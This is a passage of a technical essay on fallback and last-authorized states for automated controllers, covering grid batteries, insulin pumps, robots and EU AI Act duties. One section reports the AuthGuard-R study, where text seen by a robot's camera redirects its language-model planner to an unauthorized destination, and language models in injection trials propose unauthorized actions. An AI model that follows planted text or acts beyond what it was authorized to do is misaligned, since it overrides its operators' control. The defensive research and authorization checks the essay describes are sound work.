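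The time until harm, $T$, rules out the most options. If the trigger takes $t_d$ to detect the problem and the plant takes $t_r$ to reach a target, that target is usable only if

$$t_d + t_r < T.$$

For a handoff, $t_r$ should be the response time of a slow operator. Suppose harm begins after ten minutes and operators respond in six on average, but one in ten takes fifteen. A handoff with no further fallback then fails at least one time in ten, even though the average response is fast enough.

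When the answer is unknown, the designer should treat it as unfavorable. For example, the battery can't measure which end of the feeder is live, so it can't determine whether the approval covers tonight's supply. Assuming it doesn't makes the battery too cautious on some ordinary evenings, but the loss is small if the cautious target is easy to leave.

For the rerouted feed, the questions put the inverter's fast voltage limit first. The droop curve was approved for the usual feed, so it is ruled out for now. Ramping down to zero power is easy to undo, so the battery can do that next while it alerts the operator. If the operator knows the new arrangement and thinks the droop curve suits it, she can switch it on. She also has to help the distant customers, since none of these steps does. If ten batteries are reverting together, they should ramp down one after another.

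Designers can work out most of these answers months ahead, so that evening the controller mainly has to compare measured conditions with the approved range.

### Five insulin systems that lose the same sensor

Automated insulin pumps offer an unusual comparison, because five competing systems face the same event and respond differently. People with type 1 diabetes need a slow background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the basal rate every five minutes. When the readings stop, the algorithm has lost its input. A July 2026 chart from ADCES, the American association of diabetes educators, describes what each system then does:

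| System | When the readings stop | If they stay away | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | A fixed rate that the algorithm works out | Programmed rates, once a countdown expires | From programmed rates, only after a finger-stick reading |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed rates, with manual mode after 20 minutes | No change | By itself |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, a fixed rate that the algorithm works out | No change; it never goes to manual mode | By itself |
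| twiist | Programmed rates, within 30 minutes | No change | By itself |
| iLet | Automation continues on finger-stick readings that the user enters | No insulin after 72 hours | By itself |

Most of the six questions have the same answer for all five. Without insulin, glucose climbs rather than settling safely, and this can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Serious harm usually takes hours. The user is close by but may be asleep, and nobody can take back a dose. Pumps that revert at the same time do no extra harm, unlike the inverters in the Blue Cut fire, because one patient's glucose doesn't depend on another's.

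The systems differ mainly in what they can fall back to. The t:slim and twiist algorithms adjust the user's programmed basal rates, so those rates are in use every day and make a natural fallback. The other algorithms don't use programmed rates. The 780G calculates its own basal rate from the patient's total daily insulin and updates it at midnight, and the Omnipod 5 does something similar at each pod change. The programmed rates on the 780G can therefore become outdated without anyone noticing, so its own recently calculated rate is a reasonable first choice, even though nobody approved it.

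When a sensor drops out, only the input has failed, and the algorithm's estimate of the patient's needs from yesterday is probably still good. Using that estimate therefore doesn't break the rule that a failed model shouldn't choose its own fallback. The estimate is a weaker choice when the patient has changed. According to Medtronic's *MiniMed™ 780G System User Guide*, the pump also goes to its fixed rate after seven hours of delivering basal insulin at its maximum, which could mean illness or a blocked tube. The fixed rate is meant to minimize the risk of low glucose. A patient who has needed the maximum for seven hours probably has high glucose, so a lower rate may let it climb further until the user answers the alert. In a similar situation, the Omnipod 5 stays in automated mode and prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause.

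The 780G keeps its fixed rate for up to four hours and shows a countdown to manual mode. The older 770G allowed only 90 minutes, according to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, and a routine sensor change could keep it on the fixed rate for that whole time. The 780G's limit leaves more time, but the new sensor must still finish warming up within four hours of the last reading. A time limit like this needs to be longer than the most common harmless interruption, or ordinary maintenance will trigger the next fallback.

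Medtronic also makes sure the next fallback exists. The 780G won't start automation until the user has saved a pattern of basal rates. The pump gives no message when these rates are missing, so without that check a user could drop into manual mode and receive no basal insulin. Manual mode has an optional feature that suspends insulin when glucose is low, but it needs the same sensor as the automation, so it can't help while the readings are gone.

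The iLet instead keeps its algorithm running on fingerstick readings that the user enters. The user measures and the device decides, which is the reverse of how Waymo uses its remote agents. This works for as long as the user keeps entering readings, up to 72 hours. The iLet then stops delivering insulin, and because it has no programmed rates, it has no approved configuration to return to. It shows the user's recent daily doses, which can help someone work out injections. ADCES calls a backup plan for insulin "vital" if the interruption lasts longer than 72 hours. The last fallback therefore depends on supplies and knowledge that aren't part of the device.

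### How people fare in these modes

No study seems to have compared how people fare in these fallback modes. Most published figures describe how much time people spend in automation overall.

The 780G has the best data on switching. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that participants in the pivotal trial spent over 94 percent of the time in automation and each left it 1.2 times a week. About 0.5 of those 1.2 weekly exits came when the fixed rate timed out, either because nobody had calibrated the sensor or because it had expired. The Simplera Sync sensor now sold with the 780G doesn't need calibration, so the first cause may be rarer today. About a quarter of exits happened overnight. If "overnight" means eight hours, or a third of the day, exits were only a little less common at night than their even share, so a design can't assume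 the user will be awake.

Among the 4,120 users in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, the system itself ended automation 0.4 times per user per week, or about 21 times a year. Users wore the sensor 92.2 percent of the time and were in automation 94.1 percent of the time. Unless the two percentages have different denominators, users spent some of the time counted as automation without a sensor, perhaps on the fixed rate.

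The Omnipod 5 figures have a similar problem. In *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026), users spent a median of 98 percent of their time in automated mode after a year. The system never moves anyone to manual mode, which partly explains the high figure, and the figure may include hours in the limited mode. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* found that the open-source version of Loop, the algorithm that twiist uses, automatically adjusted the basal rate at least 83 percent of the time. The device data couldn't show what the system was doing the rest of the time.

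Outcomes are also hard to measure. Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of sensor readings between about 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. When the sensor fails, the record has a gap for the period when the fallback was running. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, which studied the t:slim's algorithm, didn't fill such gaps. It included only people with readings at least 75 percent of the time, and it reported glucose results without separating automated from manual periods. A proper comparison would probably need participants to wear a second sensor whose readings the pump didn't receive.

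A small crossover trial gives a rough idea of how much time in range is lost by reverting from automation. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, time in range was 10.5 percentage points higher with automation than with the participants' usual pump therapy. The 4,120 users of the 780G spent 4.2 percent of their time in manual mode. If their time in range was 10.5 points lower during those periods, they lost an average of 0.44 points overall, or about six minutes a day. That loss is small, but the average is little help in judging the rare night when a fixed rate is badly wrong.

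### Fallback ladders

The 780G moves from automation to a fixed rate and then to programmed rates. Engineers call a sequence like this a fallback ladder. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe one for robots whose actions have to pass a fixed set of safety checks. If no candidate action passes, the robot has four rungs:

1. It stops, using a braking maneuver that engineers have verified in advance.
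2. It reverses along its recent path to the last place where some action passed the checks.
3. It plans again, with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. It asks a person to take over remotely and saves its observations for later study.

The robot tries the rungs in order "until one succeeds". Taken literally, this means it would never get past the first rung, because the verified stop should always work. Presumably the robot stops first and then uses the other rungs to get moving again. This order makes sense for a robot that is safe when stationary, because stopping needs no diagnosis and leaves the later options open. A weakness of the second rung is that somebody may have walked into the space behind the robot since it passed through.

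The safety checks keep the first fallback, the verified stop, available by rejecting any action that would make it impossible. Using one fallback must also leave the others usable. For example, if the battery on the feeder opens its switch and its radio draws power from the same line, it may no longer be able to call the operator.

Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a system reaches each rung, since a robot can avoid collisions simply by stopping all the time. Their simulations, with 600 episodes for each version, show why the success and collision rates aren't enough:

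| Version | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With the safety checks | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| With the checks and a learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The checks prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. A learned ranking of the permitted actions then recovered some of the lost progress. The ladder also ran less often, though the drop from 11 to 8 percent is small enough to be due to chance. All three researchers work for a robotics company, and none of these tests used a real robot.

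Despite their argument, the published results give only one total for the whole ladder, which doesn't separate the ladder's contribution from that of the people who intervened. In the last version, people intervened in 12 percent of episodes and the ladder ran in 8 percent, so the ladder didn't run in at least a third of the episodes where people intervened.

Suppose two fleets each use their fallback ladders 80 times in 1,000 trips. In the first fleet, 70 of those cases end with a new plan and 10 reach a person. In the second, 10 end with a new plan and 70 reach a person. Both have a fallback rate of 8 percent, but if each case that reaches a person takes ten minutes to handle, the first fleet needs under two hours of human work and the second nearly twelve.

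Counts for each rung also show whether the rungs fail together. For three rungs, the chance that all of them fail is

$$P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2),$$

where $F_i$ means that rung $i$ fails. If each fails 10 percent of the time and they are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they share a sensor, the second and third might each fail half the time once the one before has failed, and the figure rises to 25 in 1,000. A designer who knows only that each rung works 90 percent of the time in separate tests can't distinguish these cases. The 780G trial comes closer to useful reporting, because it separates exits by users from timeouts of the fixed rate, but it counts only the times the fixed rate ran out and not the times it was enough.

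### The way back

After the fixed rate times out, the 780G needs a new finger-stick reading before automation can resume, while the other four resume automatically when the sensor signal returns. Neither approach is clearly better.

If the pump must wait for the user's consent before it leaves manual mode, and the sensor comes back at one in the morning but the user wakes at seven, the pump spends six extra hours in manual mode. At the crossover trial's difference of 10.5 percentage points, that is about 38 minutes less in range. After a short gap in the data during which nobody did anything, asking for consent seems to add little.

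Automatic return is more dangerous when somebody did act during the outage. Suppose a user sees a glucose of 200 while the sensor is out and injects two units with a pen, each of which will lower glucose by 40. When the sensor reconnects half an hour later, most of the injected insulin hasn't worked yet, so the reading is still near 200, and the pump has no record of the injection. If it delivers two more units, glucose will fall toward 40, which is dangerously low. For this reason, Medtronic warns users not to resume automation for a period after an injection, and the FDA's guidance calls for a prompt about treatment given in the meantime. A finger-stick reading would also be near 200 and wouldn't reveal the injection, so the pump has to prompt the user to report it.

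A controller can recover some lost information only by waiting. The 780G keeps automation off for five hours after a complete reset, or after somebody has suspended insulin for four hours or more, while it rebuilds its estimate of how much insulin is still active. The same rule would suit any controller that tracks something it can't measure directly, such as one that estimates a battery's charge by adding up the current.

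How the Omnipod 5 leaves its limited mode depends on why it entered. If the sensor dropped out, automation resumes when the readings return. If the pump entered the mode after a long suspension of insulin, the user has to clear an alarm first. It seems right to base the return condition on what triggered the fallback. When the trigger was a missing input, its return is good evidence that the problem is over, so the battery's learned controller could switch back on automatically once its data link is restored. When the trigger was a sign that the model might be wrong, a person should confirm the return to automation, because the fallback can hide the problem.

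A controller that returns automatically can also switch back and forth repeatedly. If a t:slim pump's sensor kept dropping out for 25 minutes at a time, the pump would go into manual mode at each gap and back again after it. This probably does little harm, since both modes deliver basal insulin at fairly similar rates. The robots of Zhong and colleagues can tolerate even faster switching. When a ranking from a nearby server arrives too late, the robot carries on without it, which happened in 0.4 percent of decisions. If the robot made one decision after another at the median of 165 milliseconds each, that would be about once every 40 seconds. The robot applies the same safety checks with or without the ranking, so a switch can make it slower or clumsier but can't loosen the safety limits.

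If the normal and fallback modes treat the plant very differently, the designer can limit how often the controller returns from the fallback by itself. A battery that switches every half hour changes mode 48 times a day. If it may return by itself only twice in 24 hours and then has to wait for an operator, nobody has to deal with a single dropout, but a recurring fault gets attention the same day. The pacemakers' permanent Safety Mode is the extreme case because it allows no returns.

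### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear on fallbacks in the systems it classes as high-risk. The first covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

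Neither article specifies which state is safe, how quickly the system must reach it, or how long it must stay safe there. They also don't rank fallback targets or specify when automation may resume. Literally halting an insulin pump would be safe only briefly, so a manufacturer would have to interpret a halt as ending automation while basal insulin continues. Article 14's stop button also requires someone to press it, while most of the fallbacks here start when the controller detects a problem with nobody watching.

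The duties don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed postponing them, and an amending law of July 2026 set new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. These include medical devices.

The amendment also affects which controllers are covered. AI that only optimizes performance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The feeder battery's neural network is a safety component if it can push customers' voltage far enough to start a fire. The utility can argue that the network is just an optimizer if it only reduces losses within limits that other equipment enforces.

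Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I that already included cars, where Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It can also limit Articles 9 to 15 for other products whose own laws protect people equally well. The position may change again for insulin pumps, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on medical devices, would also amend the list in Annex I.

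Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail, because a system that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers how companies manage quality.

Older designs get a long exemption. If a manufacturer sells one unit of a battery controller in November 2027, it can go on selling that model without meeting either article until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. For a learned controller, the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining the network counts as a significant change. If it does, a manufacturer has a reason to leave an old network in service after the feeder has changed.

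## Specifying the last authorized state

One of the six questions for choosing a fallback is whether the approval covers present conditions. The controller can answer it only if someone has written down the conditions the approval covers in a form the controller can check. It also needs a definition of which configuration counts as the last authorized one.

### Five meanings of "last"

Suppose an engineer once studied supply from the feeder's other end, ahead of planned work that the utility then cancelled. On the evening of the rerouted feed, crews switch the supply at 7:00, but the control room doesn't update its switch map until 7:20. The battery's history then looks like this:

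| When | What happened | Configuration | Which "last" it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 | Engineer approves a cautious droop curve for supply from the other end | 0.05 MW per percentage point of voltage, at most 0.1 MW | Last approved for conditions like tonight's |
| June 3 | Engineer approves the ordinary curve for the usual supply | 0.1 MW per point, at most 0.3 MW | Last approved by a person |
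| October 12 | Technician tests a steeper curve on a bench; it passes, but nobody approves it | 0.15 MW per point, at most 0.5 MW | Last tested |
| Tonight, 7:15 | Neural network raises the discharge; no alarm | Discharge at 0.4 MW | Last running without an alarm |
| Tonight, 7:20 | Network raises it again; the new switch status arrives and the trigger fires | Discharge at 0.5 MW | Last commanded |

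When terminal voltage is 4 percent above nominal, the battery charges at 0.1 megawatts under the March curve, 0.3 under the June curve and the full 0.5 under the October curve. Under the other two configurations, it keeps discharging. An instruction to "return to the last state" could therefore mean anything from charging at full power to discharging at full power.

The last command came from the model that the trigger has just ruled out, so returning to it amounts to holding the last output. The last configuration without an alarm is little better, because at 7:15 the feed had already been different for a quarter of an hour. This reading works best when somebody has just changed the device itself, because that change is probably the cause of the problem. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system for computer networks that saves a device's configuration before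 each change and restores it automatically if later checks fail. But nobody needs to have approved the saved copy, so if someone made a bad change by hand that morning, the system would restore it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) keeps the authorized state separate from the observed state, and a difference between them can lead the system to cancel, isolate or escalate.

A bench test of the October curve can't show how the curve would affect distant customers, and the technician had no authority to accept a risk on their behalf. Testing should be required for approval but should not replace it.

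That leaves the two approvals. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes a distinction that helps here. Evidence can be valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, without applying to present conditions. For example, a test of a trading agent in calm markets is still a genuine test after a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

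$$\mathrm{Valid}(e,t)\wedge\mathrm{Applicable}(e,X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. The same test works for approvals. Tonight both curves have valid approvals, but only the March one applies, so the March curve should govern. In general, the controller should load the newest approval that passes both tests.

The best reason to prefer the June curve is that it reflects what the engineer learned after March. If she found a mistake in the meantime, the older curve may still contain it. So whenever she signs a new approval, she has to review the others and be able to revoke them.

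"Like the present ones" also needs a strict meaning. The approval should give ranges for values the controller can measure or receive, and any value it can't determine should count as not covered. If a learned similarity score made the comparison instead, the fallback would again depend on a model in unfamiliar conditions. Under the strict rule, there may be no applicable approval, as would be the case tonight without the cancelled work in March, and the controller then needs another target.

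### What the record has to hold

Here is a complete record for the June curve. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Settings | 0.1 MW per percentage point of voltage away from nominal, at most 0.3 MW either way; fast voltage limit at 105 percent |
| Software version | Inverter firmware 5.2; curve program 3.1 |
| Validity envelope | Supply from the usual substation, according to a switch status less than 30 minutes old; charge 20 to 90 percent; cell temperature 5 to 40 °C; each megawatt moves terminal voltage by at most 5 points |
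| Entry conditions | Charge 35 to 75 percent; voltage reading less than 10 seconds old; no maintenance flag on the feeder |
| Permitted actions | Charge and discharge along the curve, approaching it by at most 0.1 MW per minute; open the switch; send alarms |
| Dependencies | Terminal voltmeter, charge estimate, inverter, clock, switch status from the control room |
| Approver and authority | District protection engineer, who may approve settings for batteries up to 1 MW |
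| Issue and expiry | June 3, 2026, 9:00 a.m. to June 3, 2027, 9:00 a.m.; ends early if the software or the feeder's equipment changes |
| Proof of integrity | Digital signature over every field; revision 4, checked against a hardware counter |
| Next target | If the record is missing, altered, expired or inapplicable, or the curve isn't in control within 10 minutes: the newest other record that passes every check; if there is none, ramp to zero power over 5 minutes and call the operator |

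The entry conditions are narrower than the envelope because the battery has to stay inside the envelope until the operator can respond. Running at 0.3 megawatts for an hour changes the charge by 15 percentage points. If ten batteries raise alarms and the operator takes an hour to reach the last one, that battery has to start between 35 and 75 percent charge to guarantee that it stays between 20 and 90 percent.

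The maintenance flag covers work that makes ordinary readings misleading. *SecODD* (2026) describes a case in which maintenance throws off a system's clocks, causing one-time login codes to fail. A security agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out legitimate users. The paper's proposed remedy includes forcing the agent into a safer mode whenever the flag is set, with milder measures such as limiting the rate of login attempts.

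The controller has to keep checking the record after loading it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar record for each robot skill, listing its preconditions, permissions, risk level, a way to undo it and the environments it suits. In simulation, the system stopped 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions before they started but detected only 61.3 percent of violations that arose while a skill was running. The lower figure mainly reflects the researchers' assumption that the detectors had an average sensitivity of 60 percent. Still, a battery that leaves its envelope while following the curve has to move to the next target, which it can do only if its sensors detect the change.

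The list of dependencies lets the utility find every approval a change affects. At Knight Capital, such a list would have shown that Power Peg relied on the share counter the company moved in 2005.

A signature shows that nobody has altered the record since the engineer signed it, but not that the record is current. A controller restored from an old backup could load revision 3, which also has a genuine signature. The hardware counter prevents this because it can only count upward. *AMORT-V1* (2026) uses such a counter in industrial controllers so that a device restarting from stale data can't reuse old sequence numbers.

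A related danger is that a discharge command the neural network sent just before the trigger fired might reach the inverter after the droop curve has taken over. Shajari gives each authorization a version number that advances whenever the agent's authority changes. If a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and its limits then shrink, the system moves to version 42 and rejects the queued order. This worked in tests with a simulated broker, but it can't help until the system detects that conditions have changed, so on the feeder every command sent between 7:00 and 7:20 would still carry the current number.

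The ten-minute limit in the last row allows for the slowest ordinary transfer, from discharging at 0.5 megawatts to charging at 0.3 megawatts, which takes eight minutes. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) similarly gives each rollback a named earlier state, a corrective action and a time limit. It notes that the procedure can detect a slow platform but can't force it to respond. The final target therefore has to be one that a different device can reach. It also can't exist only in the record, because the controller would have no target if the record were missing, so the engineers have to build the ramp to zero power into the inverter itself.

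Because the switch status may be up to 30 minutes old, the battery can use the droop curve for up to half an hour after the link to the control room fails, instead of dropping straight to zero. The risk is that crews reroute the feed during that time. With two reroutings a year, the chance of this in any given half hour is about 1 in 8,800, but it is higher when the link is down because a storm can cause both the rerouting and the lost link.

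### Changes that undo themselves

Approving a configuration remotely is risky because a mistake can cut the link the engineer needs to correct it. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), the internet standard RFC 6241, describes a remedy called confirmed commit. The device applies the new configuration provisionally and must undo it unless a confirming message arrives within a time limit, which is 600 seconds by default. The device also undoes the change if it reboots before confirmation. If the engineer's session ends before then, the device does the same unless she attached a token that lets her confirm from another session.

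Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same ten-minute default in the company's equipment. An engineer locked out by a change only has to wait for the device to restore her access. The method works because the device takes the cautious action if nobody responds, whereas an ordinary alarm requires somebody to respond.

For the battery, ten minutes is enough to show that the engineer can still reach the inverter, but not that the new curve works. If she loads the curve at 10 a.m., the evening peak is nine hours away. The standard allows her to send another provisional commit with a longer limit before the first one runs out. With a limit of 12 hours, the curve would stay provisional until about 10 p.m., after the peak. She would need the token, because without it, closing her laptop would undo the change.

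Another limitation of confirmed commit is that it restores whatever configuration was running before the change, whether or not anyone had approved it. If a colleague changed something else in the meantime, the reversal may erase that too, so Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration first. Some devices also keep a separate startup configuration. Unless somebody copies the confirmed change there, the next reboot will restore the old settings, even if it happens months later.

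A utility could combine the two ideas by keeping the previous record as the fallback until the engineer has watched the new one through one evening peak and confirmed it.

### Signed missions for robots

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies signed records to robots that get their plans from a language model. In the paper's example, an operator authorizes a hospital robot to carry medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 2:30 p.m. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as a new instruction and plans a safe route to Station 103, a destination the operator did not authorize.

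A collision check wouldn't stop that plan, so AuthGuard-R also checks whether the operator authorized it. The operator signs a mission that lists the robot, permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits, required conditions and an expiry time. A fixed program compares each proposed action with the mission, and a separate safety check examines its physical effects. The robot acts only if both checks pass. Text in the camera's view can influence the plan but can't change the mission. If the station really has closed, the operator has to sign a new version of the mission.

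When anything is wrong with the authorization, the system rejects the action. That includes a bad signature, an expired mission, a missing field, stale information about the robot's state and a crash in the checking program. A rejection leaves the robot wherever it was, but the design also allows for a small set of emergency actions that somebody approves in advance under a separate policy, such as:

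- stopping;
- releasing a dangerous force;
- returning to a marked safe position;
- asking a person for help.

Chepuri and Srivastava describe this set of emergency actions but didn't test it. Each action needs its own entry conditions because the actions have different requirements. For example, a robot that has lost track of its position can still stop, but it can't safely return to a marked spot.

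In tests of the authorization check, the program passed 16 component tests and was then given 11 unauthorized actions designed to be physically safe. The safety check alone accepted all 11, while the safety and authorization checks together rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. Another 240 trials used two language models, which were given false instructions meant to mislead them. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program rejected all 109.

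These results are good evidence that authority shouldn't depend on the planner, because the check worked equally well with two very different planners. They are weaker evidence of how well the check would work in service, partly because the trials used no robot or physics simulator. The check compares fields by fixed rules, so more trials of the same kind would add little. The trials also included only seven legitimate actions. Even if those were a random sample, a program that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate requests would have about a 6 percent chance of accepting all seven.

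A signature protects whatever the approver wrote, including any omissions, and this is the most important weakness for a last authorized state. In one early run, the operator intended the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition, so the program accepted an unwarranted return. After the researchers added the condition, the program rejected the same action.

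Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that old missions can become valid again if the register of completed and revoked missions returns to an earlier state. This is a problem for a controller whose fallback is itself a rollback. If the feeder battery restored its whole disk from a backup, it could restore the droop curve but lose the record that the engineer had revoked another curve. The register therefore has to be stored where the rollback can't change it.

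### Whether a controller may approve its own settings

Suppose the battery's controller keeps learning and finds that a droop setting of 0.12 megawatts per point holds the voltage steadier than the approved 0.1. It could store the new value as the authorized one without anyone's approval.

There is a reasonable case for letting a controller fall back to a setting it learned itself, without an engineer's approval. Feeders change as customers add solar panels and electric cars, so a learned setting may suit the feeder better than one an engineer signed last year, just as an insulin pump's recently calculated rate can suit a patient better than old programmed rates. Approval also takes time. If 500 batteries each propose a new setting every week and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, the utility needs more than 4,300 hours of review a year. With that many proposals, engineers would probably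 start approving settings without checking them carefully.

Approving bounds in advance avoids most of this work. Suppose the engineer shows that every setting from 0.05 to 0.15 is acceptable under the conditions in the record. Each megawatt moves the voltage by at most 5 points, so the product that determines stability is at most 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, safely below 1. The controller's choice of 0.12 then needs no new approval, because it falls within the range a person has already approved.

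The main objection is that the controller selects 0.12 because it worked well on ordinary evenings, but will need the fallback when conditions aren't ordinary. A setting promoted on that basis is just the last one that ran without an alarm, relabeled as authorized. Promotion can also carry a measurement error into the fallback. If the voltmeter slowly drifts until it reads 2 points low, the controller learns settings that suit the false readings, and those settings become the authorized copy.

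The bounds also have to be fixed. Suppose a rule lets the controller move up to 10 percent from the last authorized value, and each promotion resets the starting point. Ten steps can then take the setting from 0.1 to 0.26. If each megawatt moves the voltage by 4 points, the product is 1.04 and the curve is unstable, even though every step stayed within the 10 percent limit.

Shajari sets roughly the same limit. Learning can change what an agent is able to do, but only a separate authorized decision can change the upper limit on what it may do. After a learned change that affects the basis for its authority, the agent can drop to a restricted mode until it passes new tests, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the earlier tests explicitly covered that kind of change. The bounds on the droop setting are an example of the last option.

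Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, compared ways of putting new versions of a robot's skills into service. One was to replace the old version at once. Another was a series of checks, including a trial in isolation and a "shadow" trial in which the new version receives live inputs but controls nothing. These are the results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 simulated runs:

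| Method | Task success | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 65.5% | 0% |
| Replace at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Staged checks | 67.4% | 0% |

The staged checks prevented the unsafe activations but kept only about a quarter of the improvement in task success, and the differences in success are small enough to be partly chance. In a separate test, the initial screening accepted all 18 harmless versions and blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty ones, leaving six for later stages to catch. When an active version began to misbehave, rollback succeeded in 79.8 percent of cases. The failures are another reason to include the next target in the record.

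The study supports independent checks more than human approval. It doesn't show that a person has to approve each version, because fixed rules outside the learning process made most of these decisions. But the researchers designed the faults, and the checks might do worse against faults that nobody anticipated. The study also compared the checks with an extreme alternative, immediate replacement without even fixed bounds.

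For the battery, the controller could reasonably choose settings within fixed bounds, provided that a separate program checks each choice. The controller shouldn't be able to widen the bounds, relax the entry conditions, extend the expiry date or overwrite the engineer's setting. The controller's learned setting and the engineer's setting can then both serve as fallbacks. If the controller has only lost its data link, the learned setting is probably better. If the trigger suggests that the model is wrong, the battery should use the engineer's setting.

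It should be possible to widen the bounds later, but only by a person's decision. *ARC-2* (2026) sets out steps for restoring a suspended system's authority: a period in which people confirm every consequential output, then a supervised trial, then an audit and, for systems whose authorization was revoked, full recertification. It argues that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection rather than fix the problem. Similarly, an engineer who doubts she will get a second review will probably ask for very wide bounds the first time.

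## Keeping the last authorized state current and tested

The engineer approved the June curve for a year, but the curve can stop suiting the feeder well before the year ends. Some changes are temporary, such as a rerouted feed that goes back to normal when the repair crew leaves. Others are permanent, and many happen so slowly that nobody notices them.

### How an approval goes stale

Sometimes the plant itself changes. Suppose the feeder battery's cells age until it stores 1.6 megawatt-hours instead of 2. An hour at 0.3 megawatts now changes the charge by nearly 19 percentage points instead of 15. A battery that starts at 35 percent, the lowest charge the entry conditions allow, can then drop to 16 percent before the operator responds, which is below the 20 percent minimum the approval covers.

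The surroundings can also change while the plant stays the same. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) gives an example from the transmission grid. A remedial action scheme automatically detects a particular grid condition and responds with a drastic preset action, such as disconnecting customers or a generator. If demand grows in the area that a scheme disconnects, it will remove more load than its designers intended. If the scheme operates by mistake, it may overload other equipment.

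A dependency can change without anyone touching the battery. Suppose the utility installs new control-room software that sends the feeder's switch status once an hour. The June record requires a status less than 30 minutes old, so the droop curve is unavailable half the time. The learned controller may run for months before a trigger exposes the problem.

A configuration can also become unsafe when someone discovers a weakness in it. Suppose researchers find that inverter firmware 5.2 accepts commands without checking who sent them, and the utility installs version 5.3. The June record still lists 5.2, so if the fallback restores everything in the record, including the firmware, it also restores the vulnerability. An attacker who can trigger the fallback, perhaps by jamming the switch-status signal, can then choose when the vulnerability returns.

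Loading only the June settings onto firmware 5.3 avoids this, but nobody has tested that combination, and an untested combination ruined Knight Capital's rollback. The utility should retest the fallback with each security update and set the device to reject the old firmware. If the update is urgent, the battery can run for a few days with the ramp to zero power as its only fallback. A plant that can't safely stop needs the retest before the update, or temporary protection such as a disconnected network link.

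The operators' skills can fade too. The June record assumes that an operator will respond within an hour and know what to do. But the people who used to set the battery's power by hand may have retired, and automation gives their successors little chance to practice.

### How much of the time an approval is stale

Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, at an average of $\lambda$ a year, and engineers review the configuration every $T$ years and correct whatever they find. The chance that nothing has changed $t$ years after a review is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time the configuration is stale:

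$$S = 1-\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = 1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

For short intervals, the share of time the configuration is stale is about $\lambda T/2$, because a change occurs on average half an interval before the next review. With one relevant change a year, the configuration is stale about 12 percent of the time under quarterly reviews and 80 percent under five-yearly ones. Keeping the share below 5 percent would require a review about every 38 days.

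The share is higher at the moments that matter, because changed conditions are a common reason for the trigger to fire. If the trigger is $k$ times as likely to fire while the configuration is stale, the share of triggers that find it stale is

$$\frac{kS}{kS+1-S}.$$

With one change a year and $k=10$, the figures are:

| Review interval | Stale on average | Stale when the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
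| 35 days | 5% | 33% |
| 3 months | 12% | 57% |
| 1 year | 37% | 85% |
| 5 years | 80% | 98% |

The factor of ten is a guess. For a trigger that detects a stuck sensor, $k$ is probably close to 1, but for one that detects a changed plant it could be far above 10. A stale configuration may also still work, since a change can be large enough to need a review but leave the droop curve usable.

The rate of change matters as much as the interval. With one relevant change every ten years, a five-year interval leaves the configuration stale only 21 percent of the time. A utility can estimate the rate from its own reviews. If yearly reviews of 100 batteries find a relevant change at 26 of them, $\lambda$ is about 0.3 per year, and configurations across the 100 batteries are stale about 14 percent of the time.

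### Review intervals on the power grid

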